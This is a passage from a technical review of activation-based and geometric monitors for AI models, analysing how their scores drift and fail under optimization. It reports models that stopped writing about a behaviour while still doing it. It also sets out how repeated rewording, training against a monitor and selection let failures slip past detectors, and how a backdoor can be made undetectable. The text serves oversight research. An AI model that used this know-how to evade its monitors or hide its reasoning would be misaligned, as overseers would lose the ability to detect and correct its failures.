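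Shire and Kim tested only probes. A neighbourhood score should need more repair, because the update also makes its reference set out of date. A distance adds up changes along every direction, while a linear probe responds to changes along only one. Suppose activations have 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and an update shifts each one by 0.3 standard deviations. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would rise to about 2 percent for a probe that reads a single coordinate, and to more than 33 percent for a Mahalanobis score that still uses the old reference data.

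The builder therefore has to run the whole reference set through the new model before resetting the threshold. For 40,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, this means processing 40 million tokens, a small job for a company that serves a chatbot. But the builder must have kept the original texts, not just their activations, which may conflict with promises to delete users' conversations. The best layer and number of neighbours may also have changed, and choosing them again requires labelled failures or a rule that works on the new model. The rule that Yin and colleagues used on Llama-2 often picked a poor layer on newer models.

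## What changes when something optimizes against the monitor

A model update changes a monitor's scores by accident. Scores can also change because a person or a procedure rewards low ones. Almost all the good detection results for geometric scores come from tests in which nothing rewarded low scores.

### Three sources of pressure

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a forbidden task can keep rewording the request until the monitor misses it. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of such requests, and each rewording independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through. Fourteen attempts then give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 59 attempts give a 95 percent chance. Rewordings of one request are not independent, so the true numbers could be higher or lower. Still, a detection rate measured on single attempts is a poor guide to how often someone who keeps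 trying will succeed.

If a developer penalizes a model during training for every alarm the monitor raises, training adjusts the model's weights in whatever way lowers the penalty. This may remove the failure or only its trace in the activations, since either change lowers the penalty equally well. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes this problem for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers have legitimate reasons to train against such monitors, since doing so can suppress unwanted behaviour to some degree. But in some experiments, the models stopped writing about the behaviour and continued to do it.

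Developers who never train on the monitor's alarms may still release the version of a model that raises the fewest, or fix the problems the monitor finds. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* points out that this too favours problems the monitor misses. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, the monitor can detect 80 of them, and the developer fixes those 80. The model is much better, but the unchanged monitor now detects none of the 20 flaws that remain.

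This kind of selection doesn't require ill intent and is often good practice. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* recommends using detectors to find which techniques remove unwanted behaviour, and says more robust detectors work better for this. Anthropic has automated a similar search, in which an AI system proposes training methods and tries to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks for each kind of failure. Those benchmarks measure behaviour, not activations, and the researchers hide another benchmark from the system because a method might improve only the scores the system can see. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the whole field applies the same pressure when developers promote models that score well on published tests and build the next generation to score higher.

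### Why a correlation can vanish

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. This is known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification: noise in the measure, behaviour at the extremes, a mistaken idea of what causes what, and an adversary.

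Noise alone can make a selected model look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses what happens when someone chooses the option with the best estimated value. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 options, the excess is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose a developer trains 30 versions of a model, each with a true alarm rate of 5 percent, and measures each rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. The version with the fewest alarms will appear to have a rate of about 4 percent.

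Blind spots do more damage, because selecting for high ratings can pick them out even when they are rare. For example, 1,000 versions of a model might each have a reliability between 0 and 1. For 990 of them, spread evenly over that range, the monitor's rating equals the reliability. The other ten have a reliability of 0, but a blind spot in the monitor gives them a rating of 1.1. The correlation between rating and reliability across all 1,000 versions is 0.93, which would look excellent in a published evaluation, but anyone who chose the ten highest-rated versions would get the ten unreliable ones that the monitor misjudged.

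El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this happens. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ an error independent of it. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

They then keep only the cases with the highest $M$ and measure the correlation that remains. If goal and error both follow bell curves, it shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are common enough, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a share $s$ of the candidates, which is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top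 14 percent at 0.99. A developer who picks the best of 100 versions keeps only the top 1 percent, which would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Nobody has measured the tail of a geometric monitor's errors under selection, so these thresholds can serve as a warning but not as a forecast. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a monitor's errors probably cluster in certain kinds of failure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where that assumption doesn't hold. Outcomes can be worse without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that maximizing the measure can do unlimited harm if the largest errors occur where the goal is least well met.

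A correlation between a measure and a goal can also fail under optimization when it comes from a shared cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are both long and good because they are informative. Selecting for length then makes answers longer without making them better. Similarly, if hard questions lead to both high LID and wrong answers, a penalty on LID could change the activations without making the questions easier or the answers more accurate.

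### A simulation of repeated selection

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models over many generations. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and a signal that counts towards the model's score on a fixed test. Models that score better leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

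Final test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 however well the test tracked true value, but final true value rose from about zero when signal and value were unrelated to 0.40 when they matched perfectly. A developer who saw only the test scores could not have told these populations apart. When signal and value were unrelated, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from a quarter to about 35 percent, because it removed beliefs with a bad signal but could not separate good from harmful ones among the rest.

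In a version of the simulation with three clusters of beliefs, Eicher reports that the deceptive share rose from 10 percent to 32 percent. That comparison exaggerates the rise because the two figures use different definitions. The 10 percent is the share of beliefs drawn from a cluster labelled deceptive, while the 32 percent counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster, which lies close to zero on both scales, meet the second definition from the start. The simulated models are also just lists of numbers, so the simulation illustrates how selection on a fixed test works but is not evidence of how fast real models would change.

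### Discarding a model or training it to pass

Selecting models by their alarms usually puts less pressure on the monitor than training on the alarms. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why with an example. Suppose 90 percent of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals the developer did not intend, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time.

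Now suppose the developer trains every model to pass, and a small change in the weights is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass. All 1,000 models may then pass, which would put the chance that a passing model is aligned back at 10 percent. The post presents this second result as likely, not certain, because it depends on the path training takes.

The advantage of discarding models depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, and a comment on the post objects that they probably don't. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that all the ideas work and a 90 percent chance that none does. Someone who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so the pass is no evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment is still 10 percent. The number of failures before the pass would be evidence, but only if the developer takes it into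 account. Real developers also use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next one, which makes selection more like training.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training on a test can sometimes be the better choice. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of alignment after a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before}.$$

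In the example, the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before the test and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test made every model pass, the ratio would fall to 1. The developer would still be better off if that training also raised the odds before the test to 2 to 1. This is a fair argument about how to get a good model, but it doesn't apply to a runtime monitor, which contributes only the ratio. With a ratio of 1, the monitor is as likely to stay silent on a bad case as on a good one.

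### What happened to LID

Ma and colleagues built a detector based on local intrinsic dimension (LID). On CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.989 for the attack they considered the most effective. To test whether an attack could evade the detector, they started from 1,000 ordinary images and searched for altered versions that would both fool the classifier and have a low LID. When the detector used a single layer, the search failed in 95.7 percent of trials on CIFAR-10, 97.2 percent on house numbers and 100 percent on handwritten digits. When the detector used every layer, the search always failed.

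Ma and colleagues concluded that an attack that took LID into account was no harder to detect. They contrasted LID with an older density score, which other researchers had shown to be much weaker against an attack that took that score into account. Although they reported a 100 percent failure rate for the attack on LID, they also wrote that LID was mainly meant to describe altered images, not to serve as a defence.

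Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested the same detector on altered images that the classifier mislabelled with different levels of confidence. Nobody had designed these images to evade the detector. At the lowest confidence, they reproduced the original result on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.99, and the detector caught 89 percent of the altered images. As confidence rose, the share it caught fell to 65 percent, then 43, and finally 40, and the AUROC fell to 0.83. The detector had an advantage in these tests, because for each level Lu and colleagues trained it on images of the same kind and confidence.

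In use, the confidence of the classifier's errors would not be known in advance, so the detector was also trained on a mixture of all five confidence levels. This gave it five times as many examples, but it performed worse. It caught less than 46 percent of altered images at every level, although it had previously caught 89 percent of the low-confidence ones. This is probably because the LID values of confident and unconfident errors differ so much that one weighted sum of them cannot separate both from normal images. The result fits the suspicion that LID partly measures how undecided the classifier is.

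The detector was also ineffective on images made with a different model and then shown to the classifier it guarded. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 1 to 23 percent of them. These figures alone are misleading, because the classifier still labelled 69 to 96 percent of the images correctly. The results of Lu and colleagues imply that, among images made at the highest confidence setting, the detector caught 35 to 38 percent of those that did fool the classifier. On handwritten digits, where nearly all images made at that setting fooled the classifier, it caught 31 to 36 percent.

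In an independent evaluation, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered images slightly so that the classifier was almost always wrong. The LID detector flagged only 3 percent of the altered images, compared with 2 percent of unaltered ones, so what remained of the robustness claim did not hold. Athalye and colleagues ask whether high LID is a property of adversarial images in general or only a by-product of certain attacks. Their result and that of Lu and colleagues both suggest that it is a by-product.

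### When a failed attempt is evidence

The stress test's results suggest that the test itself was flawed. Ma and colleagues set no limit on how far the search could change an image, so in principle it could have turned a photograph of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog. The classifier would then label the image a dog, and the detector would usually raise no alarm, since it passes about 98 percent of ordinary images. Images that met the search's goal must therefore have existed, but the search failed to find them in at least 95.7 percent of trials. It was a poor search, so we can't learn anything about the detector from its failure. Athalye and colleagues list this among the symptoms of a flawed evaluation, because an attack allowed unlimited changes should always succeed.

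The mistake was common at the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine methods from one 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven seemed robust because searches had stalled. They got past six of these completely and the seventh partially.

A failed attempt to evade a detector is stronger evidence that the detector is robust if the same attempt would rarely fail against one that is not. Suppose one detector in ten is robust. If a weak attempt fails against 95 percent of the others, its failure raises the chance that the detector is robust from 10 percent to only 10.5 percent. If a strong attempt fails against just 5 percent of the others, its failure raises the chance to 69 percent.

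*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test the strength of an attack. The defended model is changed slightly, so that an input that defeats it is certain to exist near every test image, and the same attack is then run on the changed model. If the attack cannot find an input that is known to exist, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the model is robust. For a model with a detector, a second check requires the attack to find inputs that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first check by luck, but should not pass both.

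Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11. Zimmermann's team examined the other two, found serious problems in their original evaluations, and broke them with stronger attacks. Failing the test doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it was a reliable sign in these 11 cases.

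### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Detecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly, because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely linked. A detector, in this proof, is a classifier $f$ that may also reject an input, written $\bot$. Let $x$ be an unaltered image with the correct label $y$, and let $d$ measure the distance between images. The detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if

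$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x) \le \varepsilon.$$

To be robust at some distance, a classifier that can reject inputs must accept the original image and label it correctly. It may reject altered versions within that distance, but it must never accept one and label it wrongly. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs, so it must label every altered version within that distance correctly.

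Tramèr builds a classifier $g$ from the detector. Given an input $\hat x$, $g$ runs the detector and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, $g$ searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts and returns that input's label. If there is none, $g$ guesses.

The claim is that $g$ is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where $f$ is robust at $\varepsilon$. Let $x$ be such an image, and let $\hat x$ be any altered version with $d(x,\hat x) \le \varepsilon/2$.

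1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come back empty. The original image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

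So $x'$ also lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and since the detector accepts it, its label must be $y$.

In every case $g$ returns the correct label, which completes the proof. A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Let the original image be a cat at position 0 and let $\varepsilon = 4$. The detector accepts everything between −1 and 1 as a cat, rejects everything else up to a distance of 4, and accepts everything beyond that as a dog. It rejects an altered image at 2, so $g$ searches from 0 to 4, where the only accepted inputs are cats. For an image at 3, the search runs from 1 to 5, so $g$ may label it a dog.

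The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search makes $g$ impractical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and trying just two values for each would take about $10^{925}$ attempts. No efficient search method is known for a detector built on a deep network.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, we can build a detector that rejects an input whenever another input within $\varepsilon/2$ gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepts an altered image at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The point halfway between $x$ and the altered image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. It must have the same label as the altered image, or the detector would have rejected that image, and it must have the label $y$, because the classifier is robust. The altered image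 therefore also has the label $y$. This detector also needs an impractical search, and it rejects even unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust.

### Using the proof as a plausibility check

The proof lets researchers compare a claim about a detector with what they know about classifiers, which they have tested much more thoroughly. Tramèr subtracts the detector's rates of missed attacks and false alarms, and the classifier's ordinary error rate, from 100 percent. For one detector on CIFAR-10, these rates were 19, 20 and 5 percent at a distance of 4, which leaves 56 percent. The detector would therefore yield a classifier that is at least 56 percent accurate against any change up to a distance of 2, while the best classifier known at the time was 10 percent accurate.

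Tramèr repeated this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one known. The margin was usually large, though in one case it was 7 percent against 5. Three of the 12 use the kind of scores a geometric monitor would use. The LID entry is presumably Ma and colleagues' detector.

| Score used by the detector | Images | Accuracy of the implied classifier | Best known classifier |
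|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |

The claims made for these 14 detectors were probably wrong, because most of the inventors had tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Correct claims would also have implied a breakthrough in classification, which the inventors did not mention. Researchers later broke many of the detectors.

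One objection is that the implied classifier is impractically slow, and slow classifiers may be far more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they are, but concedes that nobody has ruled it out. The best training methods already reach 100 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and fall short only on new ones, so the bottleneck seems to be data. The construction uses no more data than the detector did. Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theory, since one classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent at a given distance and a comparable detector has 37 percent at twice that distance.

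The check has a narrow scope because the proof covers only small changes to an input that the model originally handles correctly. It does not apply to natural failures, such as a blurred photograph, a hard question or a coin in an unexpected place, so a monitor might catch many of these without implying any breakthrough. The proof also requires a limit on the size of the change, measured by a true distance. Tramèr notes that even a sticker placed on an image falls outside the proof, because the usual measure of a sticker's size does not obey the triangle inequality. Prompts have no useful limit, because someone who writes a prompt can replace all of it.

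The evidence for language models is therefore experimental. Deliberate search over inputs can defeat activation monitors, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own methods for probing Gemini do little to reduce the success of attacks adapted to them. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade that monitor, although some types of monitor are harder to evade than others.

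## What a monitor would need in order to survive

Someone trying to evade a monitor can push the score below the threshold or find a failure that never raises the score. To guard against both, the monitor needs a score that is hard to move and that measures something the failure cannot occur without. The builders also have to keep the monitor out of the training process and test it much harder than most researchers have tested theirs.

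### How far a small change can move a score

The distance $d_k(x)$ from an activation $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour is hard to move. Suppose the activation moves from $x$ to $x'$. By the triangle inequality, the $k$ reference points within $d_k(x)$ of $x$ all lie within $d_k(x) + \|x'-x\|$ of $x'$, so the score cannot grow by more than the activation moved. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot shrink by more either:

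$$|d_k(x') - d_k(x)| \le \|x' - x\|.$$

An attacker can change the activations by changing the input. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the network, up to the monitored layer, stretches the distance between any two inputs. An input change of size $\varepsilon$ then moves the score by at most $L\varepsilon$. With $L = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the bound is 1.5. If a failure scores 0.4 above the threshold, this bound doesn't guarantee detection, because a shift of 0.4 would be enough to bring the score down to the threshold. Guaranteed detection would require $L$ to be below about 13.

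Known bounds on $L$ are usually far larger than that. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound for all ten is 1,024. Real inputs probably never meet the worst case in every layer at once, but a guarantee can't rely on that. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the numerical bounds for ordinary trained networks vacuous. Some architectures keep $L$ small by design, but they classify ordinary images less accurately. Language models have the further problem that swapping a single word can already be a large step.

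LID has no such bound when the neighbour distances are nearly equal. If nineteen neighbours lie close together at a distance of 0.990, and a twentieth lies at 1.000 in the opposite direction, the LID estimate is 105. If the activation moves 0.0045 towards the twentieth neighbour, the estimate rises to about 1,050. If it moves 0.005, all the distances are equal and the estimate is infinite. Moving back by 0.005 returns the estimate to 105.

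The reciprocal of LID ranks activations in the reverse order, but unlike LID, it has a bound on how much it can change when an activation moves. Moving an activation by a small distance $\delta$ changes the reciprocal by at most about $2\delta/r_1$, where $r_1$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. But the gaps that a monitor relies on are also small. Yin and colleagues found average LIDs of 9.4 for correct trivia answers and 12.4 for incorrect ones, and the reciprocals of these averages differ by only 0.026. As far as this bound shows, moving an activation by 1.3 percent of the distance to its nearest neighbour could close that gap.

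Mahalanobis distance $D$ has a bound that depends on the direction in which the reference data vary least:

$$|D(x') - D(x)| \le \frac{\|x'-x\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ is the standard deviation in that direction. If it is 0.1, an activation that moves by 1.5 can change its score by 15. For 1,024 independent coordinates, normal scores vary around 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so a change of 15 could hide almost anything. Adding 1 to every variance would reduce the maximum change to about 1.5. However, it would also mute the low-variance directions, and Janiak and colleagues found a vision transformer on which those directions carried most of the signal.

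### What researchers have certified

A more direct approach is to train a network so that a useful guarantee about its scores can be proved. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this for a classifier's confidence, which should be low on unfamiliar images. They wanted it to stay low even if someone changed every colour value in the image by up to a fixed amount.

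The proof tracks a range for every number the network computes. If $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a - 3b$ lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the confidence that any permitted alteration can produce, and training pushes this limit down. The limit always holds, but it can be much too high because the method treats the numbers as if they varied independently.

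The table gives results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar ones. An alteration could change each colour value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guaranteed AUROC is a proven lower limit on the AUROC when every unfamiliar image gets the worst alteration allowed.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
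|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Low confidence on unfamiliar images | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Proven limit for the easiest 80% of them | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Proven limit for all of them | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The guarantee barely reduces accuracy here, but it greatly weakens ordinary detection, and an AUROC of 0.542 is barely better than guessing. A classifier for house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of at least 0.97 on all four sets of unfamiliar images, even with alterations three times as large. Photographs of animals and classrooms look nothing like house numbers, whereas many CIFAR-100 images resemble those in CIFAR-10.

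Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided most of the loss in performance by proving the guarantee for a small, separate network. This network estimates the probability $p$ that an image is familiar. The system then averages the classifier's prediction, with weight $p$, and a uniform guess over the $K$ classes, with weight $1-p$. The final confidence is therefore at most $p + (1-p)/K$, whatever the classifier predicts. With ten classes and a proven limit of 0.2 on $p$, the confidence cannot exceed 0.28. The system was as accurate on CIFAR-10 as an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.898 when they were unaltered, and was guaranteed to be at least 0.461 under any alteration the proof covers.

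But a monitor in use has one fixed threshold, and the guarantee does not hold there. When Meinke and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images, neither their method nor any other at the time could prove a useful limit on the share of altered unfamiliar images it might also accept.

Another technique works with any score between 0 and 1. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their scores. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the fact that an input change of length $\varepsilon$ moves this average by at most

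$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A builder could rescale a geometric score and smooth it in the same way. However, altering each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 is a change of length 0.55. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the average could move by 0.88, almost its whole range. Reducing that to 0.1 takes a $\sigma$ of 4.4, which would bury an image whose values run from 0 to 1. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) names this as a major limitation, because strong noise also covers the defects that a detector is looking for. Smoothing also needs many runs for each input, and its guarantee applies only to the averaged score.

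These certificates cover small changes to images and concern confidence rather than neighbour distances or LID. Tramèr proved that detecting such changes is nearly as hard as classifying the changed images correctly, so there is little reason to expect a certified geometric score to do much better.

### A signal the failure cannot do without

Even a score that is impossible to manipulate is useless if the failure can occur without it. The monitor needs to measure a property so closely tied to the failure that removing the signal also removes the failure. Training against the monitor would then do no harm, since a model could only remove the signal by avoiding the failure.

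Zhang and colleagues found such a link for small alterations to images. Let $q$ be the margin, the lead of the winning class over the runner-up. To change the label, an alteration first has to erase the original lead $q(x)$, and only what remains of its budget can build a lead for another class:

$$q(\hat x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon - q(x).$$

With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the budget is 0.71. If the original lead was 0.3, a successfully altered image has a lead of at most 0.41. A detector that rejects every image with a lead of 0.71 or less therefore catches all successful alterations of this size, even if the attacker knows how the detector works.

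The difficulty is again $L$. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a local estimate from each image. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every successful attack they tried, and the proof covered 62 to 82 percent of these. But checking whether the proof covers an attack requires the unaltered image, which a monitor in use doesn't have. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6 percent of unaltered images. Training the classifier on altered images reduced this false alarm rate to 32.2 percent, with at least 99 percent of attacks still caught, but the rate is still far too high for most uses.

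No property of a model's activations can be present for every wrong answer and absent for every right one, because whether an answer is wrong also depends on the world. If a country moves its capital, a language model trained before the move keeps giving the old answer with the same activations, even though that answer is now wrong.

A narrower kind of failure might still require a particular signal in the activations, but no geometric score tested so far has been shown to measure one. Harmful requests can lie closer to safe text than other safe text does, so a request can be harmful without being far from safe text. High LID seems to be a by-product of certain attacks. A builder can test whether a failure depends on a signal by training a model to suppress the signal and checking whether the model still fails. If it does, the signal was only a by-product.

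### Detecting a planted trigger

Theory is more informative about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently when a secret trigger appears. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study backdoors as a game between an attacker and a defender, who agree on a class of functions with outputs 0 and 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of normal inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
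2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class. It must give the opposite output on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of normal inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random normal input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function. The trigger is a random normal input, so scoring inputs by how unusual they are can do no better than guessing. The randomness also prevents the attacker from starting with a function that already has a backdoor at $x^*$ and removing it, which would make the two cases look alike.

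The defender's chance of winning depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries in 1,000 dimensions, it is 1,001. If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times $\varepsilon$, the share of inputs the backdoor affects, until that chance reaches one half. A reliable defence therefore exists only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

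The defender's winning strategy is to learn a fresh copy of the function it received. The defender uses that function to label random inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Suppose the function class is the flat boundaries above and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has an 82 percent chance of containing no affected inputs. In that case, the copy is learned only from the original behaviour, and the best known method has an error rate of at most 0.5 percent. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

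If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, it also has an efficient defence. Some classes have an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm, and in some cases a defence can be much faster than learning.

Decision trees are such a case, and they also show what a necessary signal looks like. A tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after $a$ tests in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one. The two trees then disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the tested bits, and a uniformly random input matches it there with probability at least $2^{-(a+b)}$. If the backdoor affects only one input in $2^{30}$, about a billion, $a+b$ must be at least 30, so at least one of the two leaves is 15 or more tests deep.

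In an original tree with 100 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 15 or more with a probability of at most $100/2^{15}$, or 0.3 percent. A defender who raises an alarm at depth 15 therefore gets false alarms on at most 0.3 percent of random inputs and misses at most 0.3 percent of triggers. The attacker can't avoid using a deep leaf, because a rule that applies to so few inputs needs many conditions. The defender looks at how the function reaches its output, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

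Similar checks can fail on other functions. One such check might look for rare combinations of inputs at each step of a logical formula. Christiano and colleagues give a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every combination at every step occurs with probability at least one in eight. Rewriting the formula exposes a step that is true for only one input in $2^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of bits. A monitor that scores layers or neurons separately could therefore miss a rare failure, because every step in it can be ordinary.

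### A limit from cryptography

No efficient defence exists for programs in general if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of any two programs with the same behaviour.

The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and scrambles the program that computes it. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with one that works on every input except the trigger, separately stores the opposite answer for the trigger, and scrambles the modified program.

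The proof uses an intermediate program that stores the correct answer for the trigger. This program behaves exactly like the original, so the scrambling hides the difference between the two. Flipping the stored answer gives the backdoored program. The defender cannot detect the flip, because the correct answer at the trigger looks random without the full key. No efficient defender can therefore do noticeably better than guessing.

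Geometric scores and probes are both efficient defences of this kind, so neither can catch every backdoor in a sufficiently large network. The result doesn't show that ordinary training hides failures this way. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, and find it more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense.

Christiano and colleagues also point out that a defender with the full key would win easily. By analogy, access to a model's training data and history might reveal a failure that does not show in its final activations, so developers have a reason to keep both. However, the analogy has limits. If a model misbehaves when it infers that training is over, its trigger was not chosen at random, and a fresh copy trained by a similar process might learn the same misbehaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore put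 more hope in defences that find the mechanism by which the model recognises its situation.

### When normal examples are enough

A geometric monitor has to learn from normal examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues showed that this can be impossible even with no attacker and under fairly strict assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened that result and disproved a conjecture that a low VC dimension would be enough to make detection learnable.

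The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose all abnormal inputs equal the missing number. Normal and abnormal inputs then never overlap, and the rules have a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite sample of normal numbers is enough to identify the missing one.

The table summarises what they proved. "Fixed sample size" means that a builder can calculate in advance how many normal examples will be enough.

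| Assumption | Learnable from normal data? | Fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap | Not always | No |
| They lie more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the normal data have a known maximum extent |
| No overlap, and the density of either kind changes smoothly | Yes | If the normal data have a known maximum extent |
| No overlap, and the normal region has no dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
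| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The method for the second row is a nearest-neighbour monitor. It accepts an input if a normal example lies within $\tau$ of it, and otherwise rejects it. It never accepts an abnormal input, because none lies that close to a normal example, and its false alarms decrease as the reference set grows. These properties are the best theoretical support for using neighbour distance as a score.

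The support depends on knowing $\tau$ and having enough data. If normal activations fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length $10\tau$, covering it takes at least 3.9 billion balls of radius $\tau$. An attacker can increase the number needed by moving abnormal activations closer to normal ones. If the two are 2 units apart and an alteration can move the abnormal activations by 1.5, the safe radius shrinks from 2 to 0.5. In ten dimensions, each ball then has about a millionth of the volume, so the monitor needs correspondingly more examples.

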